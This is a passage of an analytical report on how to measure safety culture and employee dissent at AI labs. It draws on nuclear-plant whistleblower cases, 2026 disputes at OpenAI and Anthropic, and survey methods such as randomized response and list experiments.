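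In 2011 the plant had never run, so it had no record of leaks or shutdowns to judge it by. An assessor could only look at whether engineers found faults in the design and what managers did about them. An AI lab is in a similar position with each new model, but it has less time to respond because a model can do damage while staff are still testing it. A flaw in the plant's design could not release waste until operators put waste in.

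### The removal of Walter Tamosaitis

Walter Tamosaitis was a senior engineer at URS, a firm working on the plant. He doubted that the project had solved the problem of keeping waste properly mixed in the plant's tanks, and questioned whether Bechtel had met a contract milestone that earned it a multimillion-dollar bonus. In 2010 he lost his role on the project. His attorney said he ended up in a basement cubicle "performing no meaningful work", according to EHS Today's *Safety Board Says Hanford Site Has ‘Atmosphere Adverse’ to Safety* (2011).

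That is one side's description of the new job. But colleagues could see that an engineer had challenged a milestone and then was no longer on the project, and they could draw their own conclusions about why, whatever the official reason.

The case prompted an investigation by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a federal agency that oversees safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The Board issued its conclusions in June 2011 as *Recommendation 2011-1 to the Secretary of Energy*. *Status of DOE/Richland Operations Office Safety Culture* (Parsons, 2012) summarizes the two findings: the plant had a "chilled atmosphere", in which people kept quiet about safety because they feared the consequences, and managers at both the department and its contractor suppressed technical dissent. The Board asked the department to put its top leaders in charge of fixing these problems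 and to check whether other projects had the same weaknesses.

### Where the assessments disagreed

Two other assessments followed within about seven months. Bechtel chose and paid for the Independent Safety and Quality Culture Assessment Team (2011), which found no widespread evidence of a chilled atmosphere or suppressed dissent. The team said staff could raise issues but that the project was persistently slow to resolve them.

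In January 2012, the Energy Department's own assessors reported on their follow-up to an October 2010 review. They also examined whether perceptions of a 2010 event, presumably Tamosaitis's removal, were discouraging people from speaking up. In the federal office that supervised the project, they found no fear of retaliation but an unwillingness to challenge management decisions openly.

Each assessor had a reason to favor one conclusion. Bechtel was paying for a judgment on its own conduct, the department was assessing one of its own offices, and the Board had started from a whistleblower's case. The Board asked whether managers had suppressed dissent, while the contractor's team asked whether suppression was widespread. Their findings can both be right if managers punished only a few people whose objections threatened the schedule.

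"Widespread" is the wrong standard for a hazardous project. Most of the plant's staff had no opinion on how its tanks would mix waste, so their willingness to speak was little evidence of whether the few specialists felt free to. The contractor's distinction between raising an issue and resolving it is more useful. An AI lab should measure the two separately, because an engineer may report a fault without fear and still give up after a year without an answer.

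In 2014, a follow-up assessment found that staff in the federal office still felt unable to challenge management openly (Nartker, 2014). Some also questioned whether the office's new, more collaborative approach to Bechtel had made it a less independent overseer. An AI lab that moves its risk assessors into the teams building its models, as OpenAI has done, should ask those assessors whether the move has made them less independent. The Board closed its recommendation in July 2019, eight years after making it.

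### How the assessors gathered evidence

The 2012 assessors used a method from the NRC, the civilian nuclear regulator. The method combined documents, surveys, focus groups and interviews with standard questions, according to the Office of Enforcement and Oversight's *Assessment of the Nuclear Safety Culture and Management of Nuclear Safety Concerns* (2012). Assessors who use this kind of method also watch people at work, especially in meetings.

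Each source provides different evidence. Documents show when someone objected and who replied. Standard questions let assessors compare interviews, because everyone has had the same chance to mention a problem. In a focus group, people correct and remind each other, though a junior engineer may say little in front of a senior one. An assessor observing a meeting can see whether the chair answers a doubt or moves on to the next item. A survey then shows whether a problem raised in six interviews is common or confined to one team.

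According to the Department of Energy's *Independent Oversight Assessment, Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2012), outside experts judged the culture, while the department's own team examined how the federal office and the contractor had managed safety concerns. An AI lab should divide the work the same way, because case files can contradict what staff believe about their managers. Employees may think objections go unanswered when managers do answer them but never tell anyone else. Or they may trust a process that nobody in their department has ever used.

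An assessor can combine the sources by writing down each tentative finding, such as "managers answer objections from senior engineers faster", and listing the evidence on it from each source. If the interviews support the finding and the documents don't, the assessor should go back and ask why before deciding which to believe.

Random sampling is good for describing ordinary staff but poor for finding people who have seen an objector punished. If 5% of staff have seen this, a random sample of 30 has a 79% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% have, the chance falls to 26%. A lab should therefore also interview everyone who filed a serious objection in the past year, including those who have left.

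### A scale with described behavior

Two assessors can hear the same story and disagree about whether the manager was "fairly responsive". A behaviorally anchored rating scale reduces such disagreement by describing the behavior required for each score. A scale for an AI lab might look like this.

| Score | How the manager responded to a technical objection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Removed the objector from the work, or stopped inviting them to meetings about it |
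| 2 | Thanked the objector but gave no answer before the work went ahead |
| 3 | Gave a written reason before the work went ahead, without asking anyone independent |
| 4 | Had someone with no stake in the deadline examine the objection, then gave a written reason |
| 5 | Did everything in 4, and stated what new evidence would reopen the decision |

The assessors should apply the scale to particular objections, not to a manager's general reputation. Each should score the cases alone and write down the evidence for each score before comparing notes. On a five-point scale, two people picking scores at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time, so assessors who come that close in only 60% of cases are doing little better than chance.

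The scale also covers only objections that somebody made. If a manager's staff have all stopped objecting, there are no cases to score, and the assessor should not treat the missing score as a good one.

### Independent oversight at Millstone

At Hanford, the Board could recommend changes, but the Energy Department carried them out and assessed some of the results itself. The NRC had more power over the Millstone nuclear station in Connecticut. From 1996, it required independent oversight of how the owner handled employees' concerns as a condition of restart. The owner earned nothing from the plant while it was closed, so it had a commercial reason to cooperate.

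A regulator could impose a similar condition on an AI lab after a serious incident. For example, it could let the lab resume a suspended training program only after an outside overseer had watched how the lab handled objections for three months. By following live cases, the overseer could see whether managers keep their promises after the interviews end, which a one-time culture assessment can't show.

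Before oversight begins, the regulator should set the conditions for ending it. It might require the lab to answer 95% of objections before the work they concern goes ahead, and to have no unresolved complaints of retaliation. Without such conditions, the regulator could end up like the NRC at Davis-Besse, which had no agreed score for deciding when the culture had recovered. The lab would behave unusually well while its business was on hold, so the overseer should return a few months after work resumes.

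### Robinson's resignation and the three dismissals

No regulator had that kind of access to the AI labs during their disputes in 2026. Most of the evidence comes from people who left, anonymous staff and the companies' replies.

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October, led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson called his former colleagues capable and well-meaning, but wrote that the company was sprinting between launches without enough care. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research systems, working more with outside testers, improving its monitoring, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

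The first three measures may be worthwhile, but they don't address the complaint about haste. The last one might, if OpenAI said what it would do when a model outpaced its safeguards. An assessor would learn more from knowing whether Robinson had objected to particular launches, who answered, and what reasons they gave. A lab can ask departing staff these questions in an exit interview, preferably one conducted by an outsider.

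The dismissals are harder to interpret because the two sides disagree about the reasons. On October 1, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three employees who had mishandled sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). They were Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR, the outside group that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was told verbally that the reason was "the way I communicated with METR". Wang said the stated reason was opening an executive's email.

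A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied wrongdoing in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They said the investigation was unprecedented and OpenAI was still writing the rules during it. They said Wang had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, had asked for that access to be removed, and had reported opening the email within minutes of doing so. They also said the abrupt dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

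OpenAI answered that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns, a statement that Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) relays from CNBC. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of clear policy violations but did not disclose details. Joshua Achiam, who had left the company in July, argued that the kind of information involved was crucial to judging whether such a serious step was justified.

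An auditor with access to the files could settle some of this. The best test would be whether other employees had shared similar information with outsiders and kept their jobs. OpenAI's explanation would look weak if ten people had broken the same rule and it had dismissed only the three working on its most sensitive safety problems, but much stronger if it had always dismissed people for this. The auditor should also check whether a written rule covered the conduct at the time, and whether the company began its inquiry before or after the researchers said something unwelcome.

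Even a justified dismissal can frighten colleagues who don't know the reason for it. OpenAI could measure that effect without settling the dispute, for example by comparing the number of signed objections staff filed in the eight weeks before and after October 1. The comparison would be rough, because the company had paused some training in late September, so there may have been less to object to. A drop in signed objections alongside a rise in anonymous ones would be stronger evidence of fear.

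The researchers feared, among other things, that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. That doesn't seem to have happened, since OpenAI has chosen METR as one of the groups to assess its models from inside. An auditor should check whether those groups talk to employees, as the arrangement allows.

### The staff letter and the reported rift

Whether a letter with a thousand signatures is stronger evidence of dissent than one resignation depends on what people signed. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of several AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. They don't criticize any company's launches or treatment of staff. At one count, the statement had 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

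Management also supported the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes elite researchers as leading a rebellion at their companies. The letter is a poor measure of such a rebellion because, with the companies endorsing it, an employee who signed might have been either challenging management or agreeing with it.

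In a copy of the list saved on July 28 in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), 267 of the 1,134 signatories (24%) withheld their names. Some may have feared their employer, but others may have wanted to avoid online harassment or valued their privacy. A lab could learn more by tracking the share of its own internal objections that are anonymous over time, since most reasons for anonymity other than fear of the employer would not apply there.

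In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who thought that AI was outpacing human control. The New Voice of Ukraine adds that these sources described a split between researchers and executives over how fast to proceed. Some researchers wanted to pause the training of new models, while others were convinced that people could stay in control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that the company would not speed up training or deployment until it was confident enough in its models' safety, and would not yield to business or political pressure. Executives at both companies argued that stopping could let China overtake the United States.

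Two dozen people can reveal a serious problem, but their accounts cannot show how many of their colleagues agree. The Baker Panel's survey of BP's refineries offers a better way to measure disagreement, because it compared operators' answers with managers' at the same site. A lab could ask its staff and managers whether it should have delayed its last launch. A large gap between their answers would confirm the disagreement but would not show which side was right. An assessor has to track what happens to individual objections to learn whether the lab handles the disagreement fairly.

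### Three measures of responsiveness

The time to a reasoned answer runs from the day someone objects until a person who could change the decision replies to the argument in writing. An acknowledgment such as "thanks, we'll look into it" should not count as a reply. The lab should also report the share of objections it answered before the work in question went ahead, because a reply can be faster than the lab's average and still come too late to matter. For example, an engineer might object five days before a launch and get a careful reply eight days later, when the launch is already three days past.

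OpenAI responded publicly to the dismissed researchers' letter the next day, defending the dismissals. It also said that it had not abandoned its safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which addressed one of the letter's concerns. But its statement about a breach of trust didn't provide the clear rules the researchers had requested on how employees may work with outside safety groups.

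The second measure is the share of objections that changed a decision. The lab should count partial changes, such as an extra test or a smaller release, separately from cancellations. This share is easy to misread because it depends on which objections staff choose to raise. Suppose 12 of 60 objections change a decision one year, and 8 of 20 do the next. The share has doubled from 20% to 40%, but the number of decisions changed has fallen by a third, and staff may have learned to object only when they are sure to win.

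The third measure is what happens to objectors' careers. A lab can compare their pay, promotions, assignments and departures over the next two years with those of colleagues who had similar jobs and performance ratings before the objection. Assignments matter because Tamosaitis stayed employed after he lost his role, so a count of departures would have missed him that year. Ratings given after the objection can't be used for matching because a resentful manager may have lowered them.

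Small numbers make this measure hard to interpret at a single lab. If 10% of comparable staff leave each year and three of 12 objectors do, the objectors' rate is two and a half times as high, but chance alone would produce at least three departures about 11% of the time. With 15 departures among 60 objectors, chance would be a very poor explanation. There could still be explanations other than retaliation, because people who disagree with a company's direction are more likely both to object and to leave. Someone outside management should hold the records, since a manager could use a list of objectors to retaliate.

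### Why overruling an objection can be right

None of these measures should have a target of 100%, except perhaps the share of objections answered in time. Objectors are sometimes wrong and sometimes contradict each other. One researcher may think a safeguard is too weak while another thinks it blocks useful safety work, and a manager cannot satisfy both. If a lab receives 50 objections in a year and five identify a real fault, a rule that every objection delays a launch by a week would cause 45 weeks of needless delay. Staff would also learn that they could stop any project they disliked by objecting to it.

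Whether an engineer was treated fairly doesn't depend on who was right. If Bechtel had met its milestone, removing the engineer who questioned it would still have discouraged others from speaking up. A manager may also reasonably overrule a correct objection if the evidence at the time was weak. An assessor should criticize a decision made without a reason, by someone whose bonus depended on it, or without an inexpensive test that could have settled the matter.

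A lab can also learn from the objections it overruled. Once a year, an outsider could review 40 of them and count the cases in which the predicted problem later occurred. If there are two, managers are probably weighing objections reasonably well. If there are 15, managers are probably too ready to dismiss objections, and the lab should check whether those cases had anything in common, such as the same executive or an approaching launch.

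### An interview guide

The questions below are about particular events, because people may answer yes to "Do you feel able to object?" just to be polite. An outside interviewer should ask the questions in the same order and with the same wording each time, and promise not to share the answers in a form that identifies anyone.

1. "Tell me about the last safety-related decision you disagreed with. What did you do?" If the person did nothing, the interviewer should ask why before moving on.
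2. "Who answered you, when, and what reason did they give?" The assessor can check this against messages and the date on which the work went ahead.
3. "What evidence could have changed the decision, and did anyone look for it?" A good answer names a test or a result. If the objector and the manager name different ones, they may never have understood each other.
4. "Think of the last person you saw object to a training run or a launch. What happened to them afterwards?" Several people may describe the same case, so the assessor should count cases as well as mentions.
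5. "Is there a concern you have decided not to raise? You don't have to tell me what it is, but what do you think would happen if you raised it?"

Managers should answer a version of the first three questions about the last objection they overruled. The assessors can then score the engineer's and manager's accounts on the scale above. If the engineer's account scores a 2 and the manager's a 4, the written record should show whether an independent review happened. If it did, the manager may simply not have told the engineer.

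People have the most reason to dodge the fifth question because it asks directly about objections nobody made. Interviewers should let people answer it later, outside the office. The promise of confidentiality conflicts with the need to report any immediate danger someone describes, so interviewers should explain at the start what they would have to pass on and to whom.

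## OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements and the bias in surveys of AI lab staff

Interviews and surveys miss criticism that people have promised not to voice. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to agree never to criticize the company, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. An assessor who interviewed former staff before then would probably have heard too little criticism, with no sign that any was missing.

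### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

The news site Vox reported the terms on May 17, 2024, after two prominent people left OpenAI. According to a passage Willison (2024) quotes, the agreement forbade former employees from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who declined to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity (the part they had already earned by working there), which was probably worth millions of dollars.

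Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reports that Altman also claimed not to have known about the provision.

Vox then published company documents that made this harder to believe. In one letter, OpenAI told departing employees to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, signed it, according to a Vox passage that mhlakhani (2024) saved. Altman signed a different document, the April 2023 incorporation papers for the company that handles OpenAI's equity, according to Business Insider. Executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, so his signature doesn't prove that he knew. But the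 letter was in plain language, and at least two senior people had signed it.

OpenAI told Vox that it was contacting former employees who had signed a standard exit agreement. It promised not to cancel their vested equity and released them from the ban on criticizing the company. The promise did not mention people who had negotiated other terms, or the separate duty to keep company information confidential.

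If OpenAI never cancelled any equity, a count of cancellations would have stayed at zero, but the threat of losing money could still have kept people quiet. An assessor should therefore ask for the blank exit contract and every earlier version of it. Reading them takes an afternoon and doesn't depend on anyone being candid.

### The protections in force by December 2026

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, restricts such contracts. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers of the most powerful models may not prevent these employees from reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. This applies to reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act. Developers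 with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The monthly update would make a good behavioral indicator, since a lab can count how many it sent on time. But SB 53 has gaps that matter for a survey. A product engineer who happens to discover a danger may not count as a covered employee. Journalists and survey firms are not among the protected recipients, so someone who describes a dangerous test in an outside questionnaire can't rely on the law for protection.

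A Securities and Exchange Commission rule bars companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff who report fraud against shareholders at listed companies, which now include Anthropic. Neither covers a report that a model is dangerous if the company has told its investors the truth about it. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to cover such reports.

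Companies also have their own whistleblowing policies, which can differ by country. Under the instructions in the questionnaire in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025), a company with several regional policies should answer for the one that covers most of its managers, researchers and engineers working on frontier AI. A good answer may therefore describe a policy that doesn't cover a small foreign office.

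Staff may not know any of these rules. A lab could ask them which of the following they may tell about a safety concern without breaking their contract: a manager, a regulator, a journalist or an outside survey firm. If only 30% answer correctly, many of the others may be keeping quiet about things they are free to report.

### Six sources of bias

Most of the biases in a lab's staff survey make the lab look safer than it is.

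| Source | How it changes the answers | Likely effect on the safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of identification | People soften their criticism or skip the question | Too high |
| Confidentiality duties | People leave out specific events, particularly when an outsider is asking | Too high, mainly on questions about incidents |
| Equity | People avoid answers that could hurt the company if published | Too high in a public survey, less so in a private one |
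| Belief in the mission | People excuse faults in a company they think the world needs, or judge it by a stricter standard | Usually too high, sometimes too low |
| Nonresponse | Frightened or overworked people don't answer, or angry people answer more readily | Either |
| Departure of critics | People who objected have left before the survey | Too high |

Most of these errors inflate scores, so a low score is more convincing than a high one. If only 40% of staff say they can object to a launch, the true figure is probably no higher, but a result of 90% needs more checking.

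The sums involved can be large. According to Nolan, Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026 and later fell closer to $1 trillion. An employee whose shares were worth $1 million at the end of that first day would have had about $570,000 at a valuation of $1 trillion.

Still, an individual has little reason to lie to protect the share price, because in a survey of 1,000 people, one dishonest answer changes the result by a tenth of a percentage point. It seems more likely that people with a lot at stake persuade themselves that things are fine. In a private survey, equity could even make them more critical, because a shareholder has reason to want a fault fixed before it causes a disaster.

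Belief in the mission affects who joins a lab as well as how staff answer surveys. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic gives every candidate a culture interview, which includes a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price. The question may help Anthropic find people who care about safety, but every applicant also learns from it what the company wants to hear. Almost everyone there would therefore agree with a survey item such as "I put the mission before money." The item would be nearly worthless because it would have the same ceiling effect as the nuclear survey's statement about personal responsibility.

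A lab's survey score can improve just because critics leave. Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, of whom 200 think it is reckless. Over a year, 100 of those critics leave and the lab hires 100 people who have no complaints yet. The share who think the lab is careful rises from 80% to 90%, though nobody has changed their mind. The date of the survey can therefore affect the result too. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic over safety in September 2026, could have answered a staff survey that August but not one in October.

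### What the missing answers could hide

The possible error from nonresponse is easy to calculate. Suppose 60% of a lab's staff answer a survey and 80% of those say they feel free to speak up. That is 48% of all staff. The true share could be anywhere from 48%, if none of the 40% who skipped the survey feel free to speak up, to 88%, if all of them do.

The table shows the same calculation for other response rates, still assuming that 80% of the people who answer feel free to speak.

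| Response rate | Lowest possible true share | Highest possible true share |
|---|---|---|
| 37% (the FAA's survey) | 30% | 93% |
| 48% (the nuclear survey) | 38% | 90% |
| 60% | 48% | 88% |
| 70% (the IAEA's threshold) | 56% | 86% |
| 90% | 72% | 82% |

Surveying a bigger lab would not narrow these ranges, because their width depends only on the share of people who didn't answer. The extremes are unlikely, since nonrespondents rarely all think alike. But a lab that reports 80% without a range assumes that people who skipped the survey feel as free to speak as people who filled it in, even though fear is one reason to skip it.

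The best remedy is to ask some of the nonrespondents again. Suppose the lab has 1,000 staff and 400 did not answer. An outside interviewer picks 60 of the 400 at random, persuades all of them to talk, and finds that 30 feel free to speak. The estimate for the whole lab is then the 48% from the survey plus half of the 40% who did not answer, or 68%, with a margin of error of about five points. This would narrow the range from 40 points to ten. In practice some of the 60 will refuse, and the lab should report how many.

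This requires knowing who has answered. An outside firm can keep a list of respondents and store it separately from their answers.

### How three harmless facts identify one person

The EU's code for general-purpose AI calls for anonymous surveys, but removing names isn't enough to make a survey anonymous. If a questionnaire asks for each person's team, job and length of service, the answers from a team of 12 might look like this.

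| Job | Under 1 year | 1 to 3 years | Over 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Researcher | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Manager | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A respondent's team narrows the possibilities to 12 people, and adding the role "engineer" narrows them to seven. Adding a tenure of "over 3 years" leaves one person, and anyone who has the file and knows the team can then read all of that person's answers. Four of the 12 people have a combination of role and tenure that nobody else on the team shares. They can probably work this out while filling in the form, and may change their answers because of it.

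Hiding results for small groups, as the Baker Panel did for groups below 15, helps only if nobody can recover them by subtraction. Suppose the team of 12 and a team of 15 make up a department. The lab reports that 14 people in the department have kept quiet about a concern, including three in the larger team. Anyone can then calculate that 11 of the 12 people in the smaller team have done so, which tells their manager how nearly all of them answered.

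A lab should ask for team or job but not both, and use two broad bands for length of service. It should never receive the individual answers. Because a lab has years of each employee's messages, it could probably use a language model to identify the author of a written comment by its style. The outside firm should therefore summarize the comments and never pass on the originals.

### Randomized response

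Some people won't trust any promise of anonymity. Randomized response protects them even if someone reads their form, because chance decides whether they answer the sensitive question and the reader can't tell whether they did.

Suppose a lab asks 400 people, "In the past six months, have you kept quiet about a safety concern because you feared the consequences?" Before answering, each person privately tosses two coins. Anyone who gets two heads, which happens one time in four, must say yes whatever the truth is. Everyone else answers truthfully. The expected result is

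share of yes answers = 0.25 + 0.75 × true share

If 40% of 400 respondents say yes, the true share is (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 20%. About 100 of the 160 people who said yes were required to give that answer, which leaves 60 real cases among the 300 who answered truthfully.

A manager who sees a yes can't tell whether the person has really kept quiet or only tossed two heads. In this example, each group accounts for half of the yes answers.

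The method makes the estimate somewhat less precise. With a true share of 20% and 400 honest respondents, a direct question would have a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 2 percentage points. With the coins it is about 3.3 points, because the calculation divides the random error in the share of yes answers by 0.75. The lab would need about 1,070 respondents to reduce it to 2 points.

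That loss of precision is worth accepting if people would otherwise lie. If half of those who kept quiet would deny it when asked directly, a direct question would give 10% instead of 20%, an error far larger than the precision lost. The lab should ask directly when nobody is afraid to answer.

Randomized response fails if people don't answer as the coin toss instructs. Saying yes when it isn't true feels like a false confession, and some people will refuse. If a fifth of those who tossed two heads say no instead of the required yes, the share of yes answers falls from 40% to 35% and the estimate falls from 20% to about 13%. The lab can test for this by including a question whose answer it already knows, such as whether people have used their badge on a Sunday.

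People should also use their own coins, because the employer might have a record of a random number generated on a company laptop. The method is too imprecise for a team of 12, where the standard error would be about 19 points.

### List experiments

A list experiment estimates how common a sensitive behavior is without asking anyone about it directly. The lab randomly divides respondents into two groups. Respondents in the first group read four harmless statements, such as "I have worked from another office this year", and report only how many are true. The second group does the same with a fifth statement added, "I have kept quiet about a safety concern because I feared the consequences". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.1, the difference of 0.2 implies that about 20% of respondents have kept quiet for this reason.

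People find a list experiment easier than tossing coins, but the estimate is much less precise. With 200 people in each group and typical variation in the harmless answers, the standard error would be about 10 points. If the estimate were 20%, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 40%. Matching the coin method's standard error of 3.3 points would take about 3,700 respondents, so only the largest labs could use a list experiment for more than a rough check.

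Someone for whom all five statements are true has to answer "five", which reveals that the sensitive statement is true of them. The lab should therefore choose harmless statements that rarely apply to the same person, for example one about working mostly at night and another about never working after six.

Both methods reduce only the fear of being identified. They can't correct for people who skipped the survey or left the company, or for respondents who believe the lab is safer than it is.

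### Surveys run by outsiders, and surveys of former staff

AIWI, a whistleblowing nonprofit that surveys staff at six labs, does more than most employers to protect respondents. It doesn't track IP addresses, stores contact details separately from the answers, and makes every question optional, including the one about where a person works. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey.

If many people use this protection and leave out their employer, readers can't tell which lab has the problem. AIWI also has no staff list from which to draw a random sample, so the respondents are people who heard about the survey and chose to take part. Because AIWI campaigns for employee protections, it may attract people who feel they need them. Its survey is well suited to finding out what kinds of problems exist, but not to estimating how common they are.

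A lab can combine the two approaches by giving an outside firm its full staff list. The firm sends each person a single-use link, reports the response rate and keeps the raw answers. The contract should specify in advance which results the firm will publish, so that the lab cannot withhold poor ones. The lab should also tell staff in writing that answering the questions does not breach their confidentiality obligations. Otherwise, careful employees will leave out the events an assessor most needs to know about.

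Surveys of former staff reach critics whom a survey of current employees misses. Former staff can't be fired, but many still own shares and may want a reference, so they may hold back. Some left after a quarrel and may exaggerate, while others remember events from three years ago under managers who have since left. Before the survey, the lab should release every former employee in writing from any ban on criticism, since people who signed OpenAI's old agreement might reasonably doubt a verbal promise.

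It is best to choose the survey group before anyone leaves. At the example lab that lost 100 critics, a December survey of current staff would find that 90% think the lab is careful. A December survey of everyone employed on January 1, including those who have since left, would find 80%, the same as in January. The ten-point gap is the effect of turnover. The lab should also report the leavers' answers separately, because 100 people leaving over safety deserves more attention than a ten-point adjustment to an average would give it.

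### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

AI labs survey their staff, though not always about safety. In October 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of its employees' expectations of AI with those of US adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff but only 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

The Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran the staff survey internally from August 9 to 12 and that 1,334 people across all departments replied. The researchers did not weight the answers to match the workforce. The questions covered AI's capabilities, its adoption, its autonomy, the time it saves and whether displaced workers find new jobs.

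The response rate depends on how many people Anthropic employed and invited that August. Nolan puts the headcount at more than 5,000 in November. If Anthropic had 4,000 employees in August and invited them all, a third of them answered, and the 91% would be consistent with anything from 30% to 97% of the whole staff. The true figure is probably near the top of that range, because a person's view of future AI is unlikely to have much effect on whether they fill in a form during three working days. The same response rate would be a much bigger problem for a question about fear, because fear affects who answers.

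Anonymity also matters less here than in a culture survey, since few employees would expect punishment for a forecast about scientific discoveries. Employees' equity is a more plausible source of bias. Anthropic published the results about five weeks before it began trading as a public company, and rapid progress in AI is one reason to buy its shares. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. The public did have that option, and 12% to 21% chose it, depending on the question. Employees with no firm opinion had to guess or leave the question blank, which may have made the staff look more certain than they were.

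The survey is good evidence that many people at Anthropic expect very fast progress. It can't support any claim about Anthropic's safety culture, because a person can expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and be either careful or reckless about it. It does show assessors that the lab can collect 1,334 answers about the economy in four days, so it can also survey staff about unanswered concerns that quickly.

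Anthropic has also used a far smaller survey to help judge a model's danger. In a February 2026 risk report, it concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not easily replace entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had reached the top of most relevant tests. One of the 16 never directly answered a key question. Even if the other 15 had been a random sample and had all agreed, up to 18% of similar staff could have disagreed.

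Equity probably biases the two surveys in different directions. A shareholder gains if a public forecast makes AI look powerful, but also gains if a risk report makes the model look too weak to need costly safeguards. A lab that relies on staff opinion to decide how dangerous a model is should therefore have outsiders choose the respondents, and include some with little or no equity.

### The claim that 82% stayed silent

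Also in October 2026, the marketing firm Movchan Agency announced that 82% of AI workers had stayed silent about safety. According to *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), these respondents said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern because speaking felt professionally risky. For 54%, this had happened more than once.

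The question combines concerns about safety, capability and accuracy, which are very different. An engineer who didn't mention that a chatbot gets train times wrong counts the same as one who hid a flaw in a weapons filter. If 20 of every 100 respondents had kept quiet about safety and another 62 only about capability or accuracy, the survey would still report 82%. The question, as Mousicos describes it, also has no time limit, so someone who kept quiet in a single meeting in 2019 would be counted.

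"AI workers" is just as broad, and could cover researchers at the largest labs or programmers adding a chatbot to a shopping site. To apply the figure to AI labs, a reader would need to know where the respondents worked, how the agency found them and how many it invited. A large sample wouldn't be enough, because the margin of error, about two points with 1,000 respondents, applies only to a random sample. If the agency had advertised for people with something to say about silence at work, the true share could be far lower. A marketing agency also benefits from publishing a number that reporters will repeat.

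The survey does support the modest claim that some people who work on AI remember holding back. As reasons, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity. Promising not to fire anyone would address neither fear. A lab that wants to reassure its staff should also promise in writing that raising a concern can't affect their equity, and it should not tell other employers about the concern.

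A lab could get a better figure by splitting the agency's question into three: whether people had a safety concern in the past six months, whether they raised it and, if not, why. Suppose 100 of 400 respondents had a concern and 30 of them kept quiet. Then 30% of those with a concern stayed silent, but only 7.5% of all respondents did, because that figure includes the 300 people who had nothing to report. The lab should publish both figures and ask the second question using coin flips.

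## The EU code's risk culture indicators and the gaming of published measures

A culture measure becomes less reliable once outsiders use it to judge a company, because the company then has a reason to improve the figure by any means available. Outsiders are starting to judge AI labs this way. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists indicators of a healthy risk culture, independent groups grade labs on similar questions, and several American laws require reports or audits.

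### The seven indicators in Measure 8.3

The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers only the most advanced models. Measure 8.3 of that chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, commits signatories to promoting a healthy risk culture and gives seven examples of what would indicate one.

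| Indicator | Best evidence | What a lab might offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the lab's safety framework to staff | Survey | An email to all staff |
| Staff can challenge decisions about risk | Records of objections and replies, and a survey | A policy that invites challenge |
| Risk assessors have suitable incentives and enough independence | Pay and reporting lines | An organization chart |
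| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | Survey | A survey with easy questions |
| Staff use the reporting channels and the lab acts appropriately on reports | Records | A count of reports |
| The lab tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | A document | Nothing, since the document is enough |
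| The lab does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about serious risks | Personnel records and interviews | A policy that forbids retaliation |

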